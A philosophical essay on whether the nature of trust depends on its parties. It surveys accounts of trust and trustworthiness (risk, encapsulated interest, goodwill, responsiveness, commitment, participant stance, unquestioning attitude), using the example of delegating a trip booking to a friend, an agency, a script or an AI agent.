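# Does the nature of trust depend on who trusts and what is trusted?

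## What is a trust relation, and how could it depend on its parties?

Trust is an attitude that one party has towards another that it depends on and that might let it down. People trust friends with secrets and strangers with directions. They also say that they trust ropes, courts, their own memories and, increasingly, software that acts for them. These may be cases of one relation with different parties, or several relations that share a name. Subject-dependence is the claim that trust differs according to who or what trusts, and object-dependence is the claim that it differs according to who or what is trusted. Neither claim is clear until "differs" is defined, because trust can vary a good deal and still be the same relation.

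A traveller wants a $400 trip booked and has to hand over a payment card to get it done. The card could go to a friend who likes planning journeys, a travel agency, a fixed script or an AI agent. The fixed script is a short program that opens one booking site, picks the cheapest fare on the chosen dates and pays. The AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools or accounts. It might compare sites, shift the dates by a day to save money, or join a loyalty scheme. In each case the traveller delegates, which means handing a task to another party to carry out on the traveller's behalf, and in ordinary speech could say "I trust it to book the trip" or "I trust her to". The question is whether the trust is the same in all four cases.

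### Three places or two

Most philosophers treat trust as a three-place relation: A trusts B to do X, where A is the truster, B the trusted party and X the task. Specifying the task shows what the trust is limited to. *Trust*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field, points out that people rarely trust anyone with everything. For example, a traveller may trust a friend to find a decent fare but not to keep quiet about the destination.

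Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the source of most of the modern debate, uses a slightly different form: A trusts B with some valued thing C. Nobody can look after everything they care about alone, so people let others close enough to help, which is also close enough to do harm. B gets some discretion over how to care for C, and normally understands the limits of that discretion without being given a list. A babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the motive was kind. Baier conceded that the form distorts some cases in which it is hard to identify a C, but thought it helped more than it hindered. A similar problem arises with software. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, observes that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user must judge whether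 it should have acted at all, as well as whether the result is correct.

The trust relation may need more than three places. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, describes lending a car to an English friend who had earned an American licence in a quiet suburb and who then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusted the friend to drive the car, but only near home, and so adds a fourth place: A trusts B to do X in context C. One could instead write the context into the task ("drive the car in the suburbs"), and the choice makes little difference here. The example also shows a risk in comparing trust across parties, since a change of party often changes the task or context too. A friend booking a trip needs taste and discretion, while the script needs only to make a few clicks in a set order. If the traveller trusts the two differently, the difference in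 task alone might explain it.

Trust also need not be mutual or pass along a chain. In *Trust*, a paper that tries to sort trust's kinds, forms and degrees, Carr notes that A may trust B without B trusting A, and that if A trusts B and B trusts D, A may still not trust D. For example, the traveller may trust the friend but not an obscure booking site that the friend trusts with the card.

Contrary to the usual view, Faulkner (2015) argues in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic* that "A trusts B", and even the one-place "A is trusting", are more basic than "A trusts B to do X", which is a later, contractual form. "A trusts B" cannot mean that A trusts B to do everything, because trust always has limits, and no fixed list of tasks captures its meaning either. Anyone who trusts B must trust B to do something, but a person can trust B to do one thing without trusting B in general. Faulkner also argues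 from distrust. Nobody says "A distrusts B to do X", and a customer who does not count on a mechanic to deliver the mail does not thereby distrust the mechanic. But if a customer has never sought a second quote simply because they trust the mechanic, losing that trust would leave them distrusting the mechanic. In another example, someone bent on a foolish plan asks for another person's car keys and is refused. Refusing is the trustworthy thing to do, even though it frustrates what the truster was counting on. Finally, infants seem to trust their mothers without any thought of what a mother has undertaken to do.

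Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton reach a similar view by comparing trust to love. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes their remark that no one explains Antony's love for Cleopatra as a relation with a third place to fill. By their analogy, trust may not have a third place either.

Defenders of the three-place form have replies. Katherine Hawley defined two-place trust as reliance on someone to fulfil whatever commitments that person may have. *Trust within Limits* (2018) takes a middle position, treating "A trusts B in domain D" as the basic notion. Faulkner's case also depends on a doubtful premise, that three-place trust combines an attitude with an act of relying. The traveller can trust the friend to book carefully without ever asking the friend to book anything. If three-place trust can be only an attitude, then context can determine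 which tasks "A trusts B" covers, and the logical argument is much weaker. The car keys example is harder to answer, although a defender can say that B's actual commitments, not A's wishes, determine what trustworthiness requires.

The dispute affects how we compare parties. If the three-place form is basic, we can keep the task fixed, vary whether the trusted party is the friend, the agency, the script or the AI agent, and ask what changes. If the two-place form is basic, trusting the friend is primarily an attitude to a person, and it is far from obvious that anyone has such an attitude to a script that does one thing. The three-place form is more useful for comparison, provided we don't treat the ease of writing "A trusts the script to book the trip" as evidence that the relation is the same in each case.

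### What trust adds to reliance

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will happen or work. This doesn't require certainty or any further attitude. Most philosophers think trust is a kind of reliance with something added, and they still usually use Baier's contrast between trust and reliance to show what that is. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier also points out that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." After someone has poisoned food at the local shop, people may have to keep buying there, and may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

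Philosophers disagree about what the ingredient is: Baier took it to be reliance on the other's goodwill, and Hawley reliance on the other to keep a commitment. They agree more about how to detect it. Those who trust, in Baier's words, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Later writers have tended to drop "let down" and treat openness to betrayal as the mark of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that this was a mistake. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down, but not betrayed, when the defender misses the ball. An editor has grounds for annoyance if an author fails to deliver a promised paper, but talk of betrayal fits only if the author sends the finished paper to a rival journal, because the arrangement called for some loyalty. *Trust’s Meno problem* (2023) instead associates being let down with reliance, as something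 one may well feel about a faulty alarm clock.

By the wider marker, trust is present where failure would give the truster a grievance against the trusted party, as well as regret at the outcome. This marker seems safer than betrayal alone. If only betrayal counted, the traveller would hardly ever trust a travel agency, because a botched booking warrants a complaint and a refund but is rarely a betrayal.

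People often ignore this distinction in everyday speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus a belief that the other will come through. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other ought to come through and will do so for that reason. In a later paper, Faulkner links predictive trust to the form "trusts that". So a traveller who says "I trust the script" may mean only "I trust that it will run", and we can't conclude anything about the nature of trust from the remark.

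### Trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour

Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, trust is an attitude of the truster, and either can exist without the other. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes how trustworthy a system is, how trustworthy people perceive it to be, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour, such as delegating a task or changing one's mind on advice. In the classic model each influences the next, but in practice they often diverge. For example, people report trusting a system and then do not use it. In one cross-cultural experiment, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements by about the same amount after advice from either.

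People can also show trusting behaviour while having an attitude of distrust. In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a climber with nothing else to hold grabs a partner's hand while doubting the partner's grip, and soldiers surrender to an enemy they expect to shoot them. The paper concludes that behaviour comes first, and that the attitude is a disposition to behave in that way. Faulkner holds the opposite. Baier, in *Trust*, the Tanner Lectures, describes the attitude as a combination of belief, feeling and will. If she is right, a truster that lacked one of the three might trust only in a weaker sense, whatever it did. Either way, we cannot tell what attitude the traveller has just from seeing the traveller hand over the card.

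### Four ways of depending on the parties

Trust might depend on its parties in four ways. The parties might affect how much trust there is, so that the traveller trusts the agency more than the script. They might affect what counts as evidence for trust, such as years of acquaintance with a friend or test runs of a program. They might affect the norms of trust, which are the standards for when to trust, how closely to check and what each side owes the other. Finally, they might affect what makes the attitude trust at all, which we can call constitutive dependence.

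Writers on trust often fail to distinguish these. Carr finds that different authors use the words "levels", "forms", "kinds" and "degrees" differently. Russell Hardin, for instance, used "levels" for trust in individuals, institutions, governments and societies. Carr's own "kinds" of trust correspond to the kinds of agent that people trust, and the central question about them is how trust *should* respond to such differences. That question is about norms, and one could answer it fully while holding that trust is the same thing in every case.

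The nature of trust depends on its parties only if the dependence is constitutive. "Taller than" is the same relation between a flagpole and a child as between two children, even though the difference in height is greater in the first case, we measure poles and children with different instruments, and planning rules limit the height of buildings but not of people. Likewise, to say that trust varies in amount, grounds or proper conduct is to presuppose a single thing that varies. *Trust's Meno problem* makes a related distinction between what trust essentially is and its value. A friend's trust could well be worth more than a customer's without differing in kind.

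To test for the fourth kind of dependence separately from the other three, we can hold the truster, task and context fixed, stipulate that the other three differences are absent, and swap one trusted party for another. Suppose that the friend and the script each get 99 bookings in 100 right, that the traveller knows this equally well of both and is equally confident in both, and that the same rules cover checking and refunds. If an account of what the traveller's trust consists in applies unchanged after the swap, there is no constitutive dependence between these two parties. If some clause of the account no longer applies, the traveller's reaction to failure helps to show whether this is mere reliance or a second kind of trust. If nothing remains that could give the traveller a grievance against the trusted party, the traveller only relies on it. If something else could give the traveller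 such a grievance, there is a case for a second kind of trust. The same test works with the trusted party fixed and the truster changed from a person to, say, a company's travel department.

The test shows a difference between the friend and the script, even when they are equally reliable. If each books the wrong month, the traveller can hold the mistake against the friend, who promised to double-check, but there seems to be nobody in the script to hold it against.

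The test is harder to apply to norms. On Hawley's account, commitment is part of what makes an attitude trust, so equalising every obligation would remove the thing being tested. The test should equalise the rules about when to trust and how to supervise, but not the expectations that are part of the attitude itself. It is unclear which group monitoring belongs to. Someone who trusts a colleague to drive the car straight home, then secretly follows them, seems to have stopped trusting them. If close monitoring is incompatible with trust, then not monitoring closely is part of what trust is, and this should hold for scripts as well as friends. But if monitoring friends is merely rude, the rule against it is a norm, and the lack of such a rule for scripts doesn't show that trust itself differs between the two.

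Much of the evidence that trust "varies" does not show variation of the fourth kind. Everett and colleagues conclude that trust in AI is not one thing but differs across systems, individuals and contexts. Their review shows that people trust to different extents and respond to different cues, which is compatible with trust being a single attitude. It also distinguishes trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, which is closer to a difference in nature. In *The Conditions of Trust*, Pope (2024) calls the view that trust has a unified and paradigmatic form monism, and the view that it comes in many forms pluralism.

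With the friend as the starting point, each change of party could bring in all four kinds of dependence.

| Trusted party | Degree | Evidence | Norms | What makes it trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | High for good intentions, perhaps lower for finding fares | Shared history, knowledge of character | Close checking may insult; carelessness calls for an apology | Goodwill and personal commitment are both available |
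| Travel agency | Perhaps higher for fares, lower for tact | Reviews, licences, past bookings | A contract sets duties; checking the invoice is normal | A firm can take on commitments; its goodwill is open to question |
| Fixed script | Very high on one site, none elsewhere | Reading the code, repeated runs | Checking offends nobody; any duties fall on its author or user | Neither goodwill nor commitment, so mere reliance or a different kind of trust |
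| AI agent | May change sharply from task to task | Trial runs, records of what it did with similar permissions | The user must set limits on spending and access, and someone must answer for mistakes | It has discretion, as a friend does, but whether it can have goodwill or commitments is in dispute |

The first three columns matter a lot to anyone deciding where to send the card. The last column determines whether the traveller is choosing among four parties to trust, or among some to trust and others to rely on.

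### Persons as the model

Philosophers usually begin with trust between persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists work on trust in groups, institutions, governments, science, oneself and robots. It reports that most would agree that these forms are coherent only if they share important features of trust between persons, and so can be modelled on it. The entry adopts this view as its working assumption, but gives no argument for it and does not specify how many features a case must share. On a strict reading, relying on the script would not count as trust. On a looser one, an attitude to a firm or a program might lack goodwill and still count because it keeps another feature, such as a legitimate expectation that the other will do its part.

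In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen rejects a stronger version of the assumption, that trust is always directed at agents. Nguyen instead treats trust as a broad category with at least two kinds, one of which includes trust in objects such as climbing ropes. The disagreement is partly about who has the burden of proof. If trust between people is only the case that philosophers happened to study first, the differences between a script and a friend are weak evidence that nobody can trust the script. But if trust between people gives the word its meaning, anyone who claims to trust the script has to explain what that attitude shares with trust in a friend, beyond the expectation that the booking will go through.

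## What must a person be like to be trusted and not merely relied on?

If the traveller is right to trust a friend with the payment card, something about the friend makes it right, perhaps a good record, a stake in the friendship, kindness or a promise. Philosophers who disagree about what trust adds to reliance are in effect disagreeing about which of these matters. Karen Jones, who has defended two of the answers at different times, uses this connection to test accounts of trust in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2012. She argues that trust fits the trustworthy as fear fits the dangerous, so an account of trust has to match an account of the person who merits it. Anyone who thinks trust is optimism about another's goodwill can't also think people are trustworthy simply because they get the job done.

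An attitude can be justified without being fitting. People can trust a treacherous friend, just as they can fear a harmless spider, and Jones allows that trusting the untrustworthy may sometimes be sensible. So if the trusted party happens to lack the quality that would make trust fitting on a given account, the truster still trusts, but mistakenly. If, however, the truster knows that the party is of a kind that could never have that quality, it is hard to see how they could trust it at all. In that case, the account implies that trust is constitutively object-dependent.

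All of the accounts require a trusted person to be competent, since even a devoted friend is a poor choice for booking flights if they mix up airports. The accounts differ on what else the person needs.

### Odds and incentives

The least demanding answer is that any motive will do if it works. Jones's example of such a risk-assessment view comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta. For Gambetta, trust is how probable one agent thinks it is that another will perform an action that the first cannot yet monitor and that affects what the first will do. A person is trustworthy if the probability is high enough to make cooperation worth considering. *Demoralising Trust*, an article about what people expect of those they trust, describes trust on these views as a gamble that good odds, a large payoff or a mixture of the two can justify. Suppose a good booking would save the traveller $60 and a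 botched one would lose the whole $400. Handing over the card is then a favourable bet if the chance of success is above 400/460, or about 87%.

Jones objects that this view makes trustworthiness a relation between a person and an action that leaves out the truster. People who tend to do what they are relied on to do, whether from fear, habit, vanity or kindness, all count as trustworthy, though they have nothing else in common. The category therefore explains nothing, and nobody could work out how to encourage trustworthiness.

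A risk theorist can answer some of this. The truster's estimate explains why the truster goes ahead, and motives still matter as evidence, because fear tends to stop motivating people when nobody is watching. But the theorist has trouble explaining grievance. If the traveller put the friend's chance of success at 95% and the friend books the wrong month, an unlikely outcome has occurred, but that alone gives the traveller no complaint against the friend. The view also implies that trust is not constitutively object-dependent. Gambetta's definition mentions agents but would work as well without them, since we can estimate the probability that a rope will hold just as we can estimate the probability that a friend will succeed.

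Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account is more selective. It holds that trustworthy people want to keep their relationship with the truster going, so they count some of the truster's interests among their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an advantage of this account is that it can explain trust between people who know little about each other's motives except where their self-interest lies. An example would be a customer's trust in a travel agency that depends on repeat business.

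The encyclopedia's counterexample is a sexist employer who treats his female employees reasonably well to keep them around, so that he can daydream about having sex with them. They have an interest in his not seeing them that way, but he can ignore it as long as they don't find out. He meets Hardin's definition of trustworthiness because he has an interest in the relationship and serves enough of their interests to preserve it. The women would not call him trustworthy if they knew. Hardin's defenders could point out that trust is always limited to a domain, and that the women might trust him about pay but not about respect. This helps only a little, because he also treats them well on pay to keep them around for his daydreams.

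Jones argues the point further with a case that Hardin took from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A merchant, Trifonov, and an army officer make money together from army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Until then, he met the officer's expectations only because doing so was profitable. Hardin could reply that Trifonov was trustworthy and then stopped being so. Whether that is convincing depends on whether Trifonov was ever more than reliable, and I don't think he was.

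Hardin's account implies that the nature of trust depends on what is trusted. The trusted party must have interests, a stake in dealing with this particular truster, and enough understanding to see what the truster expects, so few parties may qualify. *Finding Trust in Government* quotes Hardin's conclusion that trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible for most citizens" of large modern societies. His account is based on self-interest, yet it rules out a kind of trust that several seemingly more demanding accounts allow.

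### Goodwill

Baier observed that people often depend on each other's psychology without trusting each other. A comedian depends on the audience's reactions, and a blackmailer on the victim's fear. Trust, Baier argued, also requires relying on the other person's goodwill. As a first approximation, it is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. The acceptance need not be a decision. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, explained that the truster need not think of betrayal at all. People can also trust someone while relying on them in other ways. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, at least while that costs the shop nothing.

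This explains why people who trust can be let down. If the traveller was counting on the friend to care, carelessness shows that the friend cared less than the traveller thought, whereas a failed habit does not show this.

Trust in strangers is a problem for the goodwill account, and Baier supplied many of the examples. People trust strangers to give them honest directions, fall asleep beside them on trains, and trust enemy soldiers not to fire on a white flag. The soldiers can hardly have much goodwill. Baier answered that minimal goodwill may be enough, and that what matters is how the other party looks after the particular thing in its power. For example, someone walking into lonely library stacks trusts the other people there with their peace and safety. If one of them shoves the newcomer out of the way of falling books, that goes beyond what the newcomer trusted them to do and calls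 for gratitude. But seizing the newcomer from behind to teach a lesson about caution breaches that trust, even if it is harmless and kindly meant.

Jones's early account kept goodwill but made trust an affective attitude of optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence. The truster need not believe that the other person will do what they are trusted to do. The goodwill could rest on friendly feeling, benevolence, honesty or conscientiousness. Jones later gave this account up because no reading of "goodwill" seemed to work. If it means liking, it excludes most strangers. It also fits doctors badly. *Demoralising Trust* points out that a doctor who is too concerned with kindness may hold back the bad news that a patient trusts the doctor to give. If goodwill includes conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes a label for any positive motive, even one with no connection to the truster.

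Carolyn McLeod proposed moral integrity instead. This would explain how people can trust a stranger to be decent without thinking the stranger likes them. But *Demoralising Trust* argues in reply that people often trust colleagues to do a good job without judging their morals, and trust those closest to them to do more than morality demands.

Goodwill also seems insufficient for trust. Holton's confidence trickster relies on the victim's good nature to get money, but plainly doesn't trust the victim. Zac Cogley replies that a truster must also believe that the other party *owes* them goodwill, which the trickster does not believe. This excludes the trickster, but only by adding an entitlement to the motive, and the entitlement alone might be what distinguishes trust from reliance.

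Unwelcome trust suggests something similar. Suppose a mere acquaintance starts to treat the traveller's friend as a confidant. The friend minds being counted on, but is unlikely to mind being thought well of. Jones's early account therefore added that the truster expects the other person to be moved favourably by the thought that the truster is counting on them. This identifies the burden on the friend, but not when the friend may refuse it.

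On these views, a trusted party must have a will but need not be human. Baier included firms and nations among the parties that people can trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones in 1996 as saying that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Jones meant the phrase to include firms and government bodies, and it leaves open which other artificial things might have a will.

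### Recognising that someone is counting on you

In her later account, Jones first asks why people need a concept of trust as well as one of reliance. People can control a river with embankments, but the river cannot anticipate what they will do. A dog can anticipate what others will do, and it adjusts its behaviour when another dog signals that it is about to attack. Share traders go further and act on what they think other traders expect, but each is still only pursuing their own aims. People can also notice that someone's plans depend on them and treat that as a reason to act. Jones thinks we have the concepts of trust and trustworthiness to pick out and encourage this ability.

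On the resulting three-place definition, B is trustworthy with respect to A in a domain D if and only if B is competent in D and would take the fact that A is counting on B there as a compelling reason to act. A counts on B when A builds an expectation about B into A's plans, so that A ends up worse off if the expectation is false. A compelling reason need not override all others, but B must either do what A is counting on B to do or have a good excuse.

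This helps to explain why goodwill seemed important. Friendship and a teacher's conscientiousness both lead people to treat "he's counting on me" as a reason. Fear does not, even though frightened people keep careful track of what others expect. Jones imagines a frightened person who is sure they will escape punishment this time. They still fear the other person in general, but they no longer have any reason to help. Self-interest fails in the same way, as Trifonov's did.

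The account requires a good deal of social understanding from B, who must be able to tell when A is counting on them and roughly for what. B will let A down if they see too little dependence and become meddlesome if they see too much. Someone from a very different culture may be willing to respond but not know when to.

One objection is that people often trust others who don't know they are being trusted. Some responsiveness theorists, including Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, hold that the truster must make the reliance clear. Jones's definition is more flexible because it concerns what the trusted person *would* do, so a passenger can trust a neighbour who has not yet noticed that the passenger is asleep. But *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes an example of Hawley's in which a friend promises your daughter to stay until the end of a party and drive her home. You rely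 on this promise and drink several glasses of wine, so you can no longer fetch your daughter yourself. You seem to trust the friend, though she may never find out that you were depending on her. It also seems enough that she keeps her promise to your daughter, even if your dependence would not have moved her.

Unwelcome trust is awkward for Jones's definition too. If the friend ignores the acquaintance who wants a confidant, the friend counts as untrustworthy to that person in that domain. Jones can accept this, because on this account trustworthiness is not a virtue. Two people may count on someone for incompatible things, and that person must then be untrustworthy to one of them. Hawley thinks the label "untrustworthy" is unfair.

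### Taking on a commitment

In a summary of her book *How To Be Trustworthy*, Hawley (2020) argues that being trustworthy means avoiding broken promises and unfulfilled commitments, rather than living up to whatever others expect. On this account, both trusting and distrusting someone to do something involve believing that they have a commitment to do it, but only when we trust them do we rely on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is the right response.

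Several of Hawley's examples change the commitment but keep the behaviour the same. A colleague who misjudges quantities always brings too much lunch, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but you have no grounds for complaint if one day there are no leftovers. But if the two of you have got into the habit of eating together, and yesterday the colleague described today's menu and you said how much you were looking forward to it, the colleague owes you an apology if there is nothing for you. In another example, two armed people meet in a lawless desert in the Wild West. If one shoots the other, that shows many vices but not untrustworthiness, because neither had undertaken to spare the other.

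The account explains distrust well. People distrust those who are merely careless, but if trust were reliance on goodwill, distrust should involve expecting ill will. The account also explains trust in strangers. Hawley's book *How to be trustworthy* treats assertion as a promise to speak truthfully, so a stranger who is asked for directions makes a commitment by answering. The stranger's motives do not matter. Someone who keeps a commitment out of vanity is trustworthy in that respect, and the truster need not assume a better motive.

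Andrew Kirton's counterexample, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns an enlisted man whose navy ship had sunk. The rescuers had a commitment to save officers first. But the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water, and the man trusted the rescuers to ignore that commitment. They kept it, and he felt betrayed. A defender of Hawley could say that the rescuers also had a commitment to save whoever was drowning, and that the man trusted them to put that one first. Hawley's notion is broad enough for this, since commitments can be implicit, unwelcome or attached to a role. The danger is that "commitment" will come to cover every case in which someone feels betrayed, just as "goodwill" came to cover every decent motive. The lunch and desert cases show that the notion has some limits, but they don't settle whether it covers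 the rescuers' case.

*Demoralising Trust* keeps the role of commitment in trust but reintroduces motive. It argues that when people trust someone, they expect that person to be motivated by a commitment, whether to an action, a project, a value or another person. This sets a higher standard than Hawley's. It also allows trust to fail without anyone having done wrong. Such a failure can hurt as much as betrayal, but it leaves the truster with no moral complaint. If that is right, a grievance is a less reliable sign of trust in intimate relationships than elsewhere.

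The two versions have different implications for whether trust depends on what is trusted. For Hawley, the trusted party must be able to incur commitments and act in accordance with them, which a travel agency can do by signing a contract and fulfilling it. If the commitment must also motivate the trusted party, we need to know whether a commitment can motivate an agency and what that would involve.

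### Someone to hold responsible

Holton's account concerns how the truster regards the trusted party more than the trusted party's motives. Trusting people means relying on them from the "participant stance", which involves treating them as persons responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Holton imagines a climber who can take either a partner's hand or a rope and thinks them equally reliable. The climber has an extra reason to take the hand, because trusting the partner moves their relationship forward. This is close to the comparison between the friend and the script that are each right 99 times in 100, and Holton finds a difference that a risk theorist would not.

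Resentment seems to respond to something other than the outcome. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non‑Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, gives the example of Sally, who tells Joanne a dark secret. Joanne passes it on to Arabella, who dies in a car accident before she can spread it. Sally loses nothing she was trying to protect, but Joanne has still betrayed her.

However, people can take the participant stance towards someone without trusting them. In one of Hawley's examples, a man relies on his partner to cook dinner every night. He regards her as a responsible person, but he knows that she does not want this to become a matter of trust, and it would be inappropriate for him to feel betrayed if she stopped. Margaret Urban Walker's development of the view may help here. For Walker, trusters expect people to act as they *should*, whether from goodwill, pride in a role or even fear of penalties.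 The man can predict that his partner will cook dinner without thinking that she ought to. Hawley responds by asking when such expectations are appropriate, and answers that they are when there is a commitment.

This account is less clear about whether the nature of trust depends on what is trusted. If trust requires only that the truster *take* the stance, then someone who sincerely blames a printer for jamming might count as having trusted it. If the stance must also be fitting, the trusted party has to be answerable for what it does. Most of the account's appeal depends on this stronger reading, because a readiness to resent things that cannot be responsible seems mistaken.

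### Trust with doubts, and trust without reliance

Some parents lend their teenager the car in the hope of making the teenager more responsible over time, even though they believe the teenager may well abuse their trust. Philosophers call this "therapeutic trust". It is a problem for any account on which trusters must expect success, because the odds may be poor and the parents may doubt that the teenager cares enough. The responsiveness account best explains why lending the car could work, since people have a reason to do something when they see that someone is counting on them to do it. But this only explains how the teenager might become trustworthy, and the parents lend the car before that has happened.

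McGeer considers such cases an especially substantial kind of trust, because the parents rely on the teenager despite their doubts. Pamela Hieronymi thinks that pure trust is a belief that the other person will come through, so people who rely on someone without that belief do not fully trust them. Holton's view is closer to McGeer's. In the game where people fall backwards into others' arms, a nervous player can decide to fall without believing that anyone will catch them, and Holton counts this as trust.

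Kelsall argues that both sides have confused trust with "trusting reliance". The parents trustingly rely on the teenager but do not yet trust the teenager. There are also cases of trust without reliance. Sarah needs a cat sitter and thinks her friends Tom and Anna are equally willing and able. She asks Tom because he lives on her street. If trust required reliance, she would trust Tom and not Anna, although her opinion of the two is the same. Kelsall then changes the case so that Anna is Sarah's mortal enemy but loves cats so much that she would look after this one as well as Tom would. Sarah still trusts Anna with the cat, so the verdict that she trusts Anna in the first case does not depend on a general trust between friends.

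*Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* gives a similar example. Alice and Alistair both offer to water Ethel's plants, and Ethel chooses Alistair because he has been having a hard time and needs a reason to get out of the house. By Hawley's definition, Ethel distrusts Alice. The article suggests revising the definition so that not relying on someone counts as distrust only if it results from doubts about them, and trust can consist in believing that one *could* rely on them if necessary.

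Kelsall goes further and removes reliance from the definition of trust. On this view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they would honour a commitment to do it if one relied on them. Close monitoring therefore rules out trusting reliance, but not trust itself. Suppose a regulator has to treat three organisations alike and imposes tight controls on all of them because one is untrustworthy. Kelsall holds that it can still trust the other two. Similarly, if the traveller's employer audits every booking as a matter of policy, that would not show that it distrusts the travel agency.

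Kelsall's other argument concerns reconciliation. Sam's wife Susan has cheated on him, and despite serious doubts, he stops himself from checking up on her. If relying in spite of doubt is trust at its most substantial, Sam trusts Susan most just after the affair, and less and less as she proves herself. Kelsall cites psychological studies in which betrayed partners say they stayed for their family or their faith, and treat the urge to look at the other's phone as a measure of how little they trust them. These reports favour the view that trust returns later, but they are not decisive, because they show how people use the word "trust", and usage varies. J. Adam Carter points out that Susan could equally well say that Sam must really have trusted her, since he relied on her without believing in her.

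The cat-sitting case seems convincing, but Kelsall's solution has a drawback, because Anna cannot let Sarah down over the cat if Sarah never asks her to look after it. Kelsall accepts this, and says that trust only disposes people to put themselves in a position where others can betray them. On this view, trust is a belief about what someone would do, and it differs from a risk theorist's forecast only because it concerns a commitment. Dropping the reliance requirement therefore makes it no easier for a thing to qualify as a trusted party, and if anything makes the commitment matter more.

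Kelsall also adds a place to the trust relation for the role in which one party trusts the other, as when Sam trusts Susan *as his wife*. The role determines whether the motive matters. People may rightly expect a friend to act from goodwill, while a politician need only be committed to public service, for whatever reason. On this view, trust could be one relation with the same structure throughout, even though it requires different things of different parties. Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude departs more radically, since it doesn't require the trusted party to have any commitments or motives.

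### The capacities that each account requires

In the table, "yes" means that trust would be misplaced if the trusted party lacked the capacity. The table omits competence because every account requires it.

| Account | Interests | Care | Understanding that one is relied on | Power to commit | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Gambetta) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | Yes, including a stake in the relationship | No | Yes, enough to track what the truster expects | No | No |
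| Goodwill (Baier) | Only those that caring involves | Yes, though it may be minimal | No, since the party may be unaware of the trust | No | Implied, since the party can let the truster down |
| Goodwill (early Jones) | Only those that caring involves | Yes | Yes, and the thought must move the party | No | Implied |
| Responsiveness (later Jones) | No particular ones | Only the care shown in responding | Yes, as a compelling reason | No | Yes, failure calls for an excuse |
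| Commitment (Hawley) | No | No | No | Yes | Implied, since a broken commitment is grounds for complaint |
| Motivating commitment (*Demoralising Trust*) | No particular ones | Only if the commitment is to a person or thing the party cares about | No | Yes, and the commitment must motivate | Not always, since trust can fail without fault |
| Participant stance (Holton, Walker) | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the stance must be fitting |
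| Commitment without reliance (Kelsall) | No | Only where the role calls for it | No | Yes | Yes, once the truster relies on the party |

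## Can things, groups and institutions be trusted?

Climbers say they trust their ropes. On almost every account of trust between persons, they may rely on a rope but would be making a mistake if they trusted it, because a rope has no interests, cares about nobody and can't make a commitment. Nguyen accepts that climbers do trust their ropes, arguing that one form of trust does not involve seeing what is trusted as an agent.

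### Ropes and ladders

A novice climber may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still worry all the way up. The novice relies on the rope but does not yet trust it. Arno Ilgner's training method has novices jump off a little above their last anchor point repeatedly until falling bores them, then do the same from higher up. The fiftieth fall teaches them little about ropes, but by then they have stopped thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb.

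Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". This attitude has two layers: a climber who trusts a rope is disposed to accept straight away that it will hold, and also to turn aside questions about whether to accept this. Nguyen models this on Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to be deflected from it. The climber may have inspected the rope carefully before trusting it, and a visible cut would reopen the question. Weaker evidence would not, even if it would have counted while the climber was still deliberating. Distrust is the opposite disposition, as when a walker tests every step on ice. There is also a neutral state between the two, as when a hiker isn't questioning the path but would start to at the first rough patch.

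This attitude can change while beliefs about the other party stay the same. After another driver lost control and hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen still believed in other drivers' goodwill as much as before and relied on them just as much, but could no longer drive without suspicion. Nguyen seems to have lost some trust in them, and accounts that define trust by the motives people attribute to others have trouble explaining this loss.

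Betrayal is harder to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Baier's contrast between trust and reliance with an alarm clock, which may disappoint its owner by breaking but does not betray anyone. Nguyen accepts that betrayal is a sign of trust, and so has to show how an object could betray someone. Nguyen starts from the fact that people say their memory or their shaking hands have betrayed them, although a memory has no goodwill and makes no promises. They react sharply because something that had worked as part of them no longer does. People can also build outside things into how they think and act, and they feel alienated from such a thing when it fails. Nguyen calls this feeling a type of betrayal, or at least something close to it. This would explain why a sudden failure of a car's steering feels like a violation while a collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying,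 and why earthquake survivors speak of the ground's treachery while farmers are only disappointed by bad weather.

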